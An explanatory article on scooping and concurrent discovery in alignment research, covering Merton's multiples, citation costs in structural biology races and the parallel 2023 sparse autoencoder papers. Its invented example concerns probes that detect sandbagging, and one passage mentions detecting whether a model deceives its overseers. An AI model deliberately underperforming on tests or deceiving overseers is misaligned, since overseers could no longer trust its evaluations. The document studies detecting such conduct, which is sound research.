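# Concurrent discovery and scooping in alignment research

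## What counts as being scooped, and why do groups converge on the same result?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and how to tell whether they do. The field is small, with groups working in companies, universities and non-profit institutes. Occasionally two or more groups reach the same result within weeks of each other. When one publishes first, researchers say it has scooped the others. Scooping happens in every science. Sociologists have written about it for about a century, and economists have more recently begun to measure it. Nearly all the numbers come from outside alignment, many of them from biology.

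### Scooping, concurrent work, priority and replication

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. In January, Group A starts a project to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The group trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on an open model, which anyone can download. By March the probe works on most of the test questions, and the group plans to submit a paper in May. On 20 March, Group B, which started in December, publishes a paper in which the same kind of probe detects sandbagging in a different open model.

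Group B has scooped Group A. Scooping means that another group publishes the main result of your unfinished or unpublished project first. The two projects are also concurrent work, meaning that the groups worked on the same question in the same period and neither built on the other's finished result. Group B has priority, which is the credit for making a result public first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, use "priority" the same way and treat getting scooped as the everyday name for losing a race for it.

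Small changes to the story show how these terms differ. If Group B had instead shown that probes fail on models trained to hide their abilities, the two projects would still be concurrent, but Group A would keep its main result and would not have been scooped. If Group B's paper had come out two years before Group A began, Group A would have missed an existing paper, not been scooped. If a Group C read Group B's paper in April and trained its own probe on a third model to check the claim, that would be an independent replication, which is a test of a published result by people who did not produce it, with their own code, data or models.

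Group A's experiments are hard to classify. Written up in June, they are concurrent work, but they also test Group B's claim about as well as Group C's experiments do. They may even test it better, because Group A chose its method and questions before it knew what answer to expect, so it could not have stopped adjusting the probe once its results matched Group B's. Group A loses priority by coming second, but its data are no less informative.

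### Degrees of independence

The condition that neither group built on the other's finished result still allows for shared sources and contact between the groups. Both might have started from the same earlier paper, whose closing paragraph suggested trying probes on sandbagging. Group B might have read an interim post (a public write-up of unfinished results, usually on a forum or a laboratory's blog) that Group A put up in February. Or members of the two groups might have talked over lunch at a workshop. The projects are still concurrent in all of these cases, but they are less independent than those of two groups that had never heard of each other.

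How much this matters depends on what the groups shared. Two groups that share only a question can still check each other's results quite well. If they share a method or a dataset, they also share its faults, and may agree because both are wrong in the same way. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, held that independent discoveries of the same thing help to confirm it, but added that scientists have sometimes reached the same error independently.

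Structural biologists, who determine the shapes of large molecules such as proteins, have an unusually clear way to show that two teams worked independently. Journals require them to upload each structure before publication to a central archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein count two projects as a race only if separate teams uploaded the same molecule before either structure became public, so neither team can have copied the other's entry. Alignment researchers have no such archive. They can use dated drafts and code to show when they had a result, but not what they had heard by then.

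Groups that converge on the same result have probably heard a good deal about each other's work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) covers the branch of alignment research that studies the computations inside neural networks. Its authors come from more than fifteen organisations, including Apollo Research, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, MIT and Goodfire. People who write papers together tend to know roughly what the others are working on. Complete independence between two interpretability groups is therefore probably rare, and "concurrent" is usually a safer word than "independent".

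### Merton on priority and multiple discovery

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. In a 1957 paper on priority, he argued that the only thing a scientist owns in a discovery is other people's recognition of having made it. This explains much behaviour that would otherwise seem petty. Merton's examples were secrecy early in a project, bitter disputes over who came first, and frequent premature publication to stake a claim. He regarded these as normal responses to an institution that rewards originality above almost everything else.

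*Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961) distinguishes "multiples", discoveries that two or more people or groups make independently, from "singletons", discoveries that somebody makes only once. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 multiples in 1922. Merton collected 264, according to Stein's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*. In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, Merton proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that look like singletons. He called singletons the "residual cases" that need special explanation, whereas most people had thought of multiples as the curiosities.

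Merton had two main reasons. The first is that some apparent singletons turn out to be multiples. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many findings unpublished, and others later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. The second is how scientists behave. In Brooke's summary, their anxiety about priority shows that they expect somebody else to make the same discovery, so a singleton is a multiple that the first publication cut short. Merton also wrote in the 1963 paper that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem.

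It is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim that every singleton is a multiple cut short. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy raises the more practical objection that a list of cases, however long, shows only that multiples can happen. Measuring how often they happen requires a count of all discoveries, including those that nobody duplicated.

The available counts suggest that few projects are scooped. Hill and Stein found 1,611 late-stage races in structural biology between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. In an older survey, *Competition in Science* (1974), Hagstrom found that more than 60 percent of American scientists had been anticipated at least once in their careers, but a career contains many projects. Only 1.2 percent of his respondents said their current project had already been anticipated. Clancy, assuming that they were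 on average halfway through, puts the risk at about 2.5 percent per project. At that rate, a scientist would need about forty projects to have a 60 percent chance of being scooped at least once. So either the per-project figure is somewhat low, or respondents applied a looser standard when they looked back over their whole careers.

These are averages over all projects, including unpromising ones, and the risk is not spread evenly. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people can see will be big, and uncommon for the rest. Stein's explanation is that scientists choose what to work on, and projects with more potential attract more of them. In the protein data, structures whose features predicted more citations also drew more deposits. Consistent with this, Hagstrom found that the scientists most likely to be anticipated were those who published a lot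 and were cited often.

Merton thought duplicated research could be useful. He noted that we rarely hear how many people tried and failed to solve a problem, so nobody knows how many attempts it takes to make a solution likely. If a funder cuts the field to a single team, the "inevitable" discovery may not happen. Duplicates also help a result get noticed, because scientists often overlook a finding the first time it is published. But he conceded, in a point that matters for alignment, that duplicated effort may well be wasteful when a problem is fairly routine and anyone who works on it seriously will solve it.

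### Why alignment is prone to convergence

Nobody appears to have counted scooped projects in alignment as Hill and Stein did for proteins, so the field's rate of scooping is unknown. They explain that such a count is hard in most fields because researchers ask open-ended questions with a variety of methods, which makes near-identical projects difficult to find, and because groups often abandon scooped projects without leaving any trace in the published record. Both problems apply to alignment. Two papers on sandbagging can overlap by half, which makes them harder to match than two projects to find the one shape of a protein. The explanation below of why convergence should be common in alignment is better supported in some parts than in others.

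The best-supported part of the explanation is shared reading. Alignment researchers read the same few sites, many of them daily. An influential paper often ends by suggesting what to try next, and its readers get the suggestion at about the same time. The groups that took up sparse dictionary learning (a way of breaking a model's activations into parts that a person can name) in 2022 and 2023 had read much of the same work. Clancy describes a rough test of whether shared reading matters, from research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War. Scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. Before the war, judging by titles, American papers resembled those from the Central Powers about as closely as they resembled each other. During the war, the two sets of papers grew less alike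 each year. The war probably also gave each side different problems to solve, so late journals may not be the whole cause. Still, this is what we would expect if scientists converge largely because they read the same things, and it is evidence against the view that they would reach the same discoveries whatever they read.

Groups probably also converge because they study the same models. Few groups outside the large companies can train a capable language model, so most work with models whose developers have released the weights. Interpretability researchers, for instance, often use GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and EleutherAI's Pythia models. A group that picks a standard model gets working code and earlier results to compare with, but it also runs nearly the same experiment as everyone else who had the same idea. This is common knowledge in the field, but no one has measured how much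 overlap it produces.

Many alignment experiments take weeks or a few months, and AI agents that write and run code are shortening them further. Taken alone, that should make scooping rarer. If there is a steady small chance each month that a stranger publishes your result, a three-month project runs about a quarter of the risk of a twelve-month one. But if four equally fast groups start at the same moment because they have all read the same paper, three of them will finish second or later however short the project is. The project's length then mainly determines how close together they finish. In a project of several years, the slower groups would see the winner's paper in time to build on it or change topic, but in a ten-week project they see it when their own drafts are nearly done. Short experiments can therefore produce a cluster of near-identical papers in a single month when groups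 share a starting point, but not otherwise.

Outsiders also cannot see unpublished work at AI companies, which employ many alignment researchers. A company may hold a result back for months while it decides whether to publish, or may never publish it. Outsiders cannot search the company's internal documents before they choose a project, though its staff can read what outsiders post. Nor can outsiders count how many results are unpublished. Structural biology, which Hill and Stein call a secretive field, gives some evidence of how concealment affects a race. Most of the losing teams in their data learned unexpectedly, near the end of their projects, that another team had solved the same structure.

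If this account is right, alignment groups should converge mostly on obvious next steps that are easy to try. Those are close to the routine problems for which Merton conceded that duplication might be wasteful. His defence of duplication applies better to harder questions, such as how to tell whether a capable model is deceiving its overseers, where any one group's success is far from certain.

### Which date counts as first

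In structural biology, it is fairly easy to tell who was first. In Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists, 80 percent said they rarely or never circulate a finding before the journal publishes it, so a result usually has one public date. An alignment result can have four public dates, which makes it harder to tell who was first.

The quickest way to publish is a forum post on LessWrong or on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site linked to LessWrong. An established user can post there within minutes of finishing the text, without review. Most interim posts appear on these forums or on a laboratory's blog. Posts on a company's blog can range from informal monthly notes to long, polished papers. They first go through whatever internal checks the company requires, and outsiders see only the date the post appears after those checks.

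The next fastest route is arXiv, the public server where most machine learning researchers post preprints. Moderators check that a submission belongs there but do not review its findings, and a paper normally appears within a few days. Conferences are the slowest route. The three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each accept main-track papers once a year, typically take three to four months to reach a decision, and meet a couple of months after that. ICLR, however, makes submissions public during review, without authors' names.

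In the invented example, suppose that Group A did put up an interim post on 10 February, showing the probe working on a handful of questions. Group B's preprint appeared on 20 March and Group A's in June. Group A submitted to NeurIPS in May and was accepted in September. Group B waited for ICLR's autumn deadline and was accepted the following January. Group A is then first on the forum and among reviewed papers, while Group B is first on arXiv. Whether Group B scooped anyone depends on whether getting the probe to work on a handful of questions already amounted to the main result, and readers who follow the forum may well answer that differently from readers who only see the conference papers.

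## What happened when several groups pursued sparse dictionary learning in 2022 and 2023?

Researchers working on sparse dictionary learning left an unusually full record of dated posts, papers and comments, so we can tell roughly who knew what and when. Two teams published the main papers within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. One was a small team whose members listed affiliations with EleutherAI, Apollo Research, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The other was the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. To undo superposition, both teams used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features.

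### Superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, and it would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) opens with an imagined image classifier like this, in which one neuron stands for the colour red and another for left-facing curves. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023), a paper from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

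One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature here is a direction in the activations that stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that each activation is a point on a plane. The layer can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. As long as only one feature is active at a time, every activation lies along one of the three directions, and later layers can distinguish the features. But each neuron's output changes for at least two of the features. And if all three are active at equal strength, they cancel out and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active. So a layer can represent more features than it has neurons only if the features are sparse, meaning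 that each is active on few inputs. Many features of text are sparse. For example, Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the tokens on which Anthropic trained its small model. Elhage and colleagues had trained very small networks and found that superposition can arise on its own when the useful features are sparse.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To undo superposition, a researcher has to find the features' directions from the activations alone. Common methods such as principal component analysis (PCA) return at most as many directions as there are neurons, two in the example. Sparse dictionary learning looks for a longer list of directions, called the dictionary, that can rebuild each activation using only a few of them at a time.

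An SAE is a simple way to do this. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, an activation x goes through two steps:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

M is the dictionary, and each of its rows is the direction of one feature. The first step measures how far x points along each direction, adds a learned offset b, and sets any negative result to zero (the ReLU function). The list c then holds the strength of each feature. The second step multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up, which gives x̂, an estimate of x. Training adjusts M and b to make the following loss small:

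L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and the researcher sets its weight, α. All the directions have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

The three-spoked wheel shows why the penalty is necessary. Take an activation that lies two units along the first spoke. Strengths of 2, 0 and 0 rebuild it perfectly. So do strengths of 3, 1 and 1, because one unit of each spoke adds up to nothing. The reconstruction error cannot separate these two answers, but the penalty is 2α for the first and 5α for the second, so training favours the sparse one. If α is too high, too few features become active and the reconstruction suffers. If it is too low, the autoencoder rebuilds its input well from many features that need not mean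 anything. (The penalty also biases the strengths downwards, a fault that both teams' autoencoders shared.)

Both teams devoted much of their papers to other tests, because a small loss does not prove that the language model uses the directions in the dictionary.

### From *Toy Models* to the interim report

Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun had applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model in 2021, before either project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the four worked on every layer of the residual stream at once. The residual stream is the running total that each layer adds its output to and passes on. Olshausen had helped develop sparse coding in the 1990s as a theory of how the visual cortex represents images.

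*Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published on 14 September 2022, gave alignment researchers a reason to try sparse dictionary learning. It gave everyone who read it that autumn the same three strategies for finding features that superposition hides: build models without superposition, apply dictionary learning to models that have it, or combine the two.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, were among the first to report on the second strategy. They posted Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in mid-December 2022. They began with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made each data point from about five of them. Then they trained SAEs on the points and checked how closely each true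 direction matched its nearest entry in the dictionary. The SAEs recovered the directions well when α was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, even with a dictionary up to eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an autoencoder might rebuild the data well without finding the directions behind it.

The same method gave unclear results on a real language model with 31 million parameters. If an SAE has found a model's true features, a second SAE with a larger dictionary should find them too. But the similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4, on a scale that runs up to 1. In December 2022, the public evidence showed that SAEs worked on artificial data, but it was unclear whether they worked on language models.

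Tristan Hume, an Anthropic researcher, commented under the report that the company had recently been working on "very similar things". Hume was the second author of *Toy Models* and later co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*. The exact day of his comment is uncertain, but it was probably soon after the report, because the reply from Conjecture's side still discusses ideas for later experiments, and Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did most of those in January and February 2023.

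Hume commented that Anthropic was already training autoencoders by gradient descent to find sparse codes for activations, and was focusing on a more robust technique and on real data. It had tried small image classifiers and artificial data simpler than Conjecture's. It had not looked at any of Conjecture's three ways of choosing the dictionary's size, one of which was to count dead features (those that never become active). The two groups had therefore arrived at much the same method within about three months of *Toy Models*, and after Hume's comment each knew about the other. The Conjecture researchers replied that they looked forward to the results.

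### Forum posts in the spring and summer of 2023

Conjecture's project then slowed down. On 30 April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted a set of slides called *Minor sparse coding update*. They had repeated the experiment on a far smaller language model, with only 64 neurons in the layer they studied, and this time the plots looked much more like those from the artificial data. They called the update scrappy and said they had had little time for the work. By June all three had left the company.

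On 2 June, members of what became the Cunningham team posted a replication of the results on artificial data. They released their code, since Conjecture's was proprietary. They mentioned two other replications, one by Adam Shai and one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. They also said they planned to try small transformers (the standard kind of language model), use automated tests to see whether the directions were easier to interpret than neurons, and move to larger models. Anyone at Anthropic who read the post had more than three months' notice of much of the September paper.

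A replication on small transformers followed on 16 June. A post on 5 July tentatively claimed more than 600 monosemantic (the opposite of polysemantic) features in a small language model. A post on 17 July reported that SAE features scored better than the alternatives on an automated test of interpretability. By mid-July, the central claim of the September paper was already public in interim posts, though with less evidence.

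The team also fixed a mistake in the earlier work. In a later comment on the Conjecture report, Sharkey, who supervised the September paper, recalled that he had mistakenly divided the penalty by the number of entries in the dictionary. This weakened the penalty as dictionaries grew and made good settings harder to find. He thought Logan Riggs had noticed the mistake while working on the new paper.

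### What Cunningham and colleagues found

The paper appeared on arXiv in September 2023. The team trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each SAE on between 5 million and 50 million activations. One training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so a group without a large budget could do this research.

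To measure interpretability at scale, the team used a procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads five pieces of text on which a feature is highly active and writes a description of what the feature responds to. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each token of ten other pieces, half of them highly activating and half random. The feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Scores were uneven among the first five features in the dictionary for one early layer. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

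On average, though, the SAE features scored well above the individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by PCA and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage was large in the early layers of the six-layer Pythia-70M. By layer 4 the SAE was about level with ICA, and in the final layer it improved little on any of the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the test may partly account for the decline, because features in late layers are often easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see.

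In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the features influence what the model does. The model reads a sentence in which Alice gives something to Bob and has to predict Bob's name at the end. The researchers ran it again with Vanessa in Bob's place, then copied feature strengths from the Vanessa run into the Bob run, a few at a time, until the prediction moved towards Vanessa. They needed to copy fewer SAE features than PCA components to get the same shift. But copying SAE features could not shift the prediction fully to Vanessa, because the SAE does not reconstruct the activations perfectly, whereas a full set of PCA components does. I would give this experiment more weight than the interpretability scores in judging whether the model uses the features, though it covers only one narrow task and 50 test sentences.

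The researchers also examined individual features. One responded almost only to apostrophes, and when they removed it, the prediction of a following "s", as in "let's", fell most. They traced another, which predicts a closing bracket, back through earlier layers to features for things that often come before one, such as dates and acronyms.

The autoencoders lost a good deal of information. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (A perplexity of 25 means the model is about as uncertain as if 25 next tokens were equally likely.) The method also worked less well on the MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons. Many features there were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active often enough to score, leaving no more usable features than neurons.

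The paper later appeared at ICLR 2024 under the same title, with Robert Huben listed first, so citations of Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) refer to the same work.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. By then the team had tried all three strategies from *Toy Models*, and the paper explains why they gave up on models without superposition. A model might have a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no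 superposition.

The team had also tried several classic dictionary learning algorithms. It preferred SAEs because they scale to very large datasets, and because a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the language model cannot access. Scalability had also been one of the main reasons Conjecture's researchers chose SAEs, along with simplicity.

Anthropic used a far smaller language model than Cunningham's team did, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. It trained its autoencoders on far more data, using 8 billion activations. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. Bricken and colleagues report that two things mattered a lot in training. More data made the features sharper, and it helped to reset features that had gone dead so that they matched activations the autoencoder was rebuilding badly.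 Dead features were the problem that had held Cunningham's team back on MLP layers.

The paper's most detailed example is a feature for Arabic script. Of the tokens on which the feature is active at all, 81 percent are in Arabic script, compared with 0.13 percent of all tokens. The share rises from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent when it is strongly active. The feature misses some Arabic text, including the prefix that corresponds to "the", but a second Arabic feature covers exactly those cases. Removing the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic, and holding it at its maximum makes the model produce Arabic after a list of numbers. No neuron matches the feature, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

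Anthropic also trained a second copy of the language model from a different random starting point and gave it its own SAE. That dictionary contained a nearly identical Arabic feature, whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original. This makes the feature less likely to be an accident of one training run, although both models learned from the same text. Anthropic acknowledged picking its detailed examples because they were easy to analyse, and argued separately that the typical feature is interpretable too. In a summary of the paper, Anthropic compared the size of the dictionary to a knob, with larger dictionaries giving a finer view of the model. If that is right, there may be no single correct list of features for two teams to agree on. Cunningham's team had seen a hint of this when accuracy fell smoothly as they made their dictionaries sparser, with no obvious best setting.

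### Huben's comparison note

On 7 October, three days after Anthropic's paper came out, Robert Huben posted a comparison note, a short text listing where his group's methods and results agreed with Anthropic's and where they differed. He warned that he had not asked Anthropic to check the note and might have misdescribed some of the company's work. The table follows his main headings and adds details from the two papers.

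| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | One-layer transformer made for the study |
| Parameters, leaving out word embeddings | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 (Huben's estimate) |
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Autoencoder weights | Tied: one matrix both detects features and rebuilds the activation | Untied: a separate matrix for each step |
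| Training data for the autoencoder | About 10 million tokens in Huben's note, 5 to 50 million in the paper | 8 billion tokens |
| Dead features | No remedy | Reset during training |
| Automated interpretability test | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 |
| Other tests | Inspection by hand; removing features; copying features between sentences; links between layers | Inspection by hand; removing features and holding them at a high value; comparison with neurons; comparison with a second model |

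Some of these differences are connected. Cunningham's team tied the weights partly to halve the autoencoder's memory use, and tying them did no harm on the residual stream. On MLP layers, the team found that more features stayed alive with untied weights, which Anthropic used there. It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap on MLP layers came from resetting dead features and how much from using hundreds of times more data, because neither paper varied one of these while keeping the rest of the other team's set-up fixed.

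Huben observed that the method now seemed to work on both the residual stream and MLP layers, and he described the two projects as a form of replication of each other. This is looser than independent replication, because neither team had tested the other's claims on the other's model. The description is still fair, because two teams with separate code, different models and different parts of the network both found directions that were easier to interpret than the model's own neurons or dimensions.

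### How independent were the groups?

Huben thought that both teams had been "pleasantly surprised" to learn of each other's work. That may well be true of him, but some people on each side had known for months. Hume had commented on Sharkey's post, and the Cunningham team's replication post of 2 June mentioned that Bricken had done the same thing at Anthropic. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also thanked Bricken, the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, for comments on the interim report. In its September paper, the Cunningham team thanked Adam Jermyn, one of the five core contributors to Anthropic's paper, for feedback on earlier versions.

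None of this suggests that either team took the other's results. Hume's comment is good evidence that Anthropic was training autoencoders on activations before it had seen Conjecture's public report, and the Cunningham team had posted most of its main findings by July. Both papers credit the interim report, and Anthropic's also cites the September paper. The two projects were concurrent but only partly independent. Both groups took the same question from *Toy Models*, knew Conjecture's version of the method, and had some idea of each other's progress. Their code, their choice of models and activations, and most of their tests were independent.

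The two groups' choice of SAEs is weak evidence that SAEs are the best tool, because both groups were following the same lead. Their results are better evidence that the method works beyond a single set-up, because SAEs gave interpretable features in such different models. The agreement is weaker support for the claim that these features are the units in which a language model really computes, because the two teams' methods may have shared flaws. Both autoencoders used the same kind of penalty, both teams relied partly on language models to judge interpretability, and all the language models studied were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

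Whether anyone was scooped depends on which result counts as the main one. Cunningham's team was first to show that SAEs find features in a language model that are easier to interpret than its neurons, beating Anthropic by weeks on arXiv and by about three months on the forums. But Anthropic was first to show that SAEs can break an MLP layer into many more usable features than it has neurons, since Cunningham's team reported in the September paper that their own method could not reliably do this. People in the field seem to have treated the two papers as parallel work. By January 2025 Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the September paper, was writing about dictionary learning with Jermyn and other members of Anthropic's team in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

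## How much does coming second cost?

Neither team in the sparse dictionary learning case seems to have suffered much from the other's paper. Their experience is weak evidence of how much coming second usually hurts, because people rarely hear about the scooped projects that went worst. The best estimate comes from structural biology, where Hill and Stein compared the winners and losers of the 1,611 races they found in the Protein Data Bank.

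### Races that the losers had almost finished

The archive makes an uploaded structure public after a year even if no paper on it has appeared, so Hill and Stein could see projects that teams finished but never published. The losing team had uploaded its structure before the winner's came out, so it would probably have been first if the winner had not existed.

In one race, two groups sought the structure of an enzyme called P450cam bound to a partner protein. A group at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a group at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and Irvine's structure became public in June, while Leiden's paper was still under review. The two structures were nearly identical. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared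 in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

A comparison like this measures the cost of coming second only if the winners would not have done better anyway. Luck decides many races, through laboratory accidents or slow reviewers, but not all of them. About 28 percent of winners came from a top-50 university, against 22 percent of losers. The advantage was small, though. Judging by the teams' track records alone, Hill and Stein would have expected winners to get about 6 percent more citations, and the structures themselves were of almost equal quality. To allow for the remaining differences, they estimated

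Y = α + β·Scooped + δ·X + γ + ε

Y is an outcome, such as citations. Scooped is 1 for a losing team and 0 for a winner, and β is how much coming second changes Y. X stands for the team's characteristics, such as its experience and university. The constant γ is different for each race, so β compares only teams that raced each other. ε is the variation in Y that the other terms don't explain.

### Publication, journals and citations

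| Outcome | Winners | Scooped projects |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 88 percent | 2.6 percentage points lower |
| Published in a top-ten journal | 32 percent | 6 points lower, a fall of nearly 20 percent |
| Citations in five years | 29 on average | 21 percent fewer |
| Among the most cited 10 percent of papers that year | 15 percent | 3.6 points lower, a fall of 24 percent |

Being scooped at this late stage rarely stopped a paper from appearing. The second paper received about 44 percent of the pair's combined citations, whereas economists modeling research races have often assumed that the loser gets nothing. These estimates changed little from Hill and Stein's June 2020 draft, which had 1,630 races. In that draft, scooped papers got 20 percent fewer citations and were 18 percent less likely to reach a top-ten journal.

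Most of the citation loss came from where the second paper appeared. In races where both papers appeared in ranked journals, the loss was 16 percent. It fell to 4 percent when Hill and Stein also adjusted for each paper's journal, so editors and reviewers probably account for nearly three quarters of the loss. Of the scooped papers in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the rival's structure came out. Hill and Stein could not see rejections, so their evidence that top journals turn scooped papers away is indirect.

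The delay between the two releases mattered as well. When the second structure came out within about a month of the first, it received as many citations. When the delay was around eight months, it received about 50 percent fewer. Some of this gap may reflect the teams rather than the delay, since a team that has lost interest in a project will also take longer to publish it.

The 21 percent is easy to misread. It is the gap between the loser and the winner, and a scientist might care more about the gap between losing a race and having no rival at all. The average winner received 28.8 citations and the loser, on these estimates, about 22.8. If every paper that cited the loser also cited the winner, a team without a rival would have received about 28.8, and the 21 percent would stand. If no paper cited both, a lone team might have received all 51.6, and the loser would be down by 56 percent.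 The true figure is probably somewhere between, assuming that a second team does not change how many people want to cite the structure. (On the same assumption, the winner can lose up to 44 percent by having a rival.)

### Later careers

Hill and Stein also tracked the scientists' other papers for five years after each race. Scientists on losing teams published about as many as those on winning teams, but their papers received 20 percent fewer citations. The loss was 34 percent for novices, whose first publication was at most seven years before the race, and 16 percent for veterans. Novices on losing teams were also 12 percent less likely to publish anything further in the life or medical sciences, while the difference for veterans was under 1 percent.

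These career figures changed more between drafts than the project figures did, so I would rely on them less. The loss of later citations was 17 percent in Hill and Stein's October 2023 draft, and the loss for novices was 28 percent in their 2020 draft. The abstracts of both drafts described the effect on careers as modest, but the published abstract does not. The effect may also fade. In Hill and Stein's online appendix (2024), the overall loss of later citations shrinks to about 3 percent over ten years, too small to distinguish from zero, although that sample is only half as large.

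Oddly, the estimated loss was smaller for first authors (13 percent) than for middle authors (24 percent), even though first authors usually have more of their reputation at stake in a paper. The figure for first authors is imprecise enough that the real losses could be equal, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that reputation from the lost paper carries over to later ones.

### Teams scooped earlier in a project

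All these teams had finished their structures before they learned of the rival. In a separate analysis, Hill and Stein studied 1,778 projects whose teams had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure. Such a team can still change its plans, and a small model in the appendix shows why it might speed up or slow down.

Suppose a project's value after m units of work is ln(1 + m), so each unit adds less than the last, and each unit uses resources worth 0.5. A researcher with no rival should stop at m = 1. Now suppose a rival publishes just as she begins, and her expected credit is multiplied by e^(−0.1m), so it shrinks as she works. If each unit still uses the same resources, she should stop earlier, at about m = 0.70. But if the rival's paper halves the resources she needs for each unit, she should continue to about m = 1.58 and produce a larger paper.

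Most of the teams in the data behaved as in the second case. They took 1.4 years longer from data collection to release than teams scooped after uploading, and they tended to include more structures. Their titles were less likely to mention structure and more likely to contain words such as "function" or "mechanism". They still received 28 percent fewer citations than the winners. This figure excludes anyone who gave up before uploading, so the full loss from an early scoop is probably greater.

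### Who loses most

Hill and Stein divided the teams into high and low reputation by the number of citations predicted from their past publications, university and experience. When two teams of similar reputation raced, the winner received about 55 percent of the citations. When a high-reputation team beat a low-reputation one, it received 65 percent. When a low-reputation team beat a high-reputation one, it received only 46 percent, less than the team that came second.

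Their explanation is that readers lack the time to judge every paper on its merits. In the model, a reader gets a noisy impression s of a paper's quality and combines it with the average quality α of work from that kind of laboratory:

estimated quality = λs + (1 − λ)α

The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and is lower when impressions are less reliable. The reader then adds a bonus f to whichever paper came first and cites the one with the higher total. In the model, two papers on the same protein have the same true quality, but the famous laboratory starts ahead by (1 − λ)(α_high − α_low). If this lead is larger than f, the famous laboratory is more likely to get the citation even when it comes second.

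Better-known and lesser-known teams produced structures of similar measured quality, which fits the model. It is harder to rule out that the better-known teams wrote clearer papers or drew more interesting conclusions from the same structure.

Being scooped seems to take about as large a share of citations from an unknown team as from a famous one. Against a famous rival, an unknown team gets 46 percent of the two papers' citations if it wins and 35 percent if it loses. Against an unknown rival, a famous team gets 65 percent if it wins and 54 percent if it loses. Each loses 11 points by coming second, which is a larger fraction of the unknown team's share, but the unknown team's main disadvantage is that readers cite it less whether it wins or loses. When the teams are evenly matched, the winner gets about 5 points more than half. A difference in reputation changes the winner's share by another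 9 or 10 points, so by this measure reputation matters about twice as much as being first.

### What scientists expect

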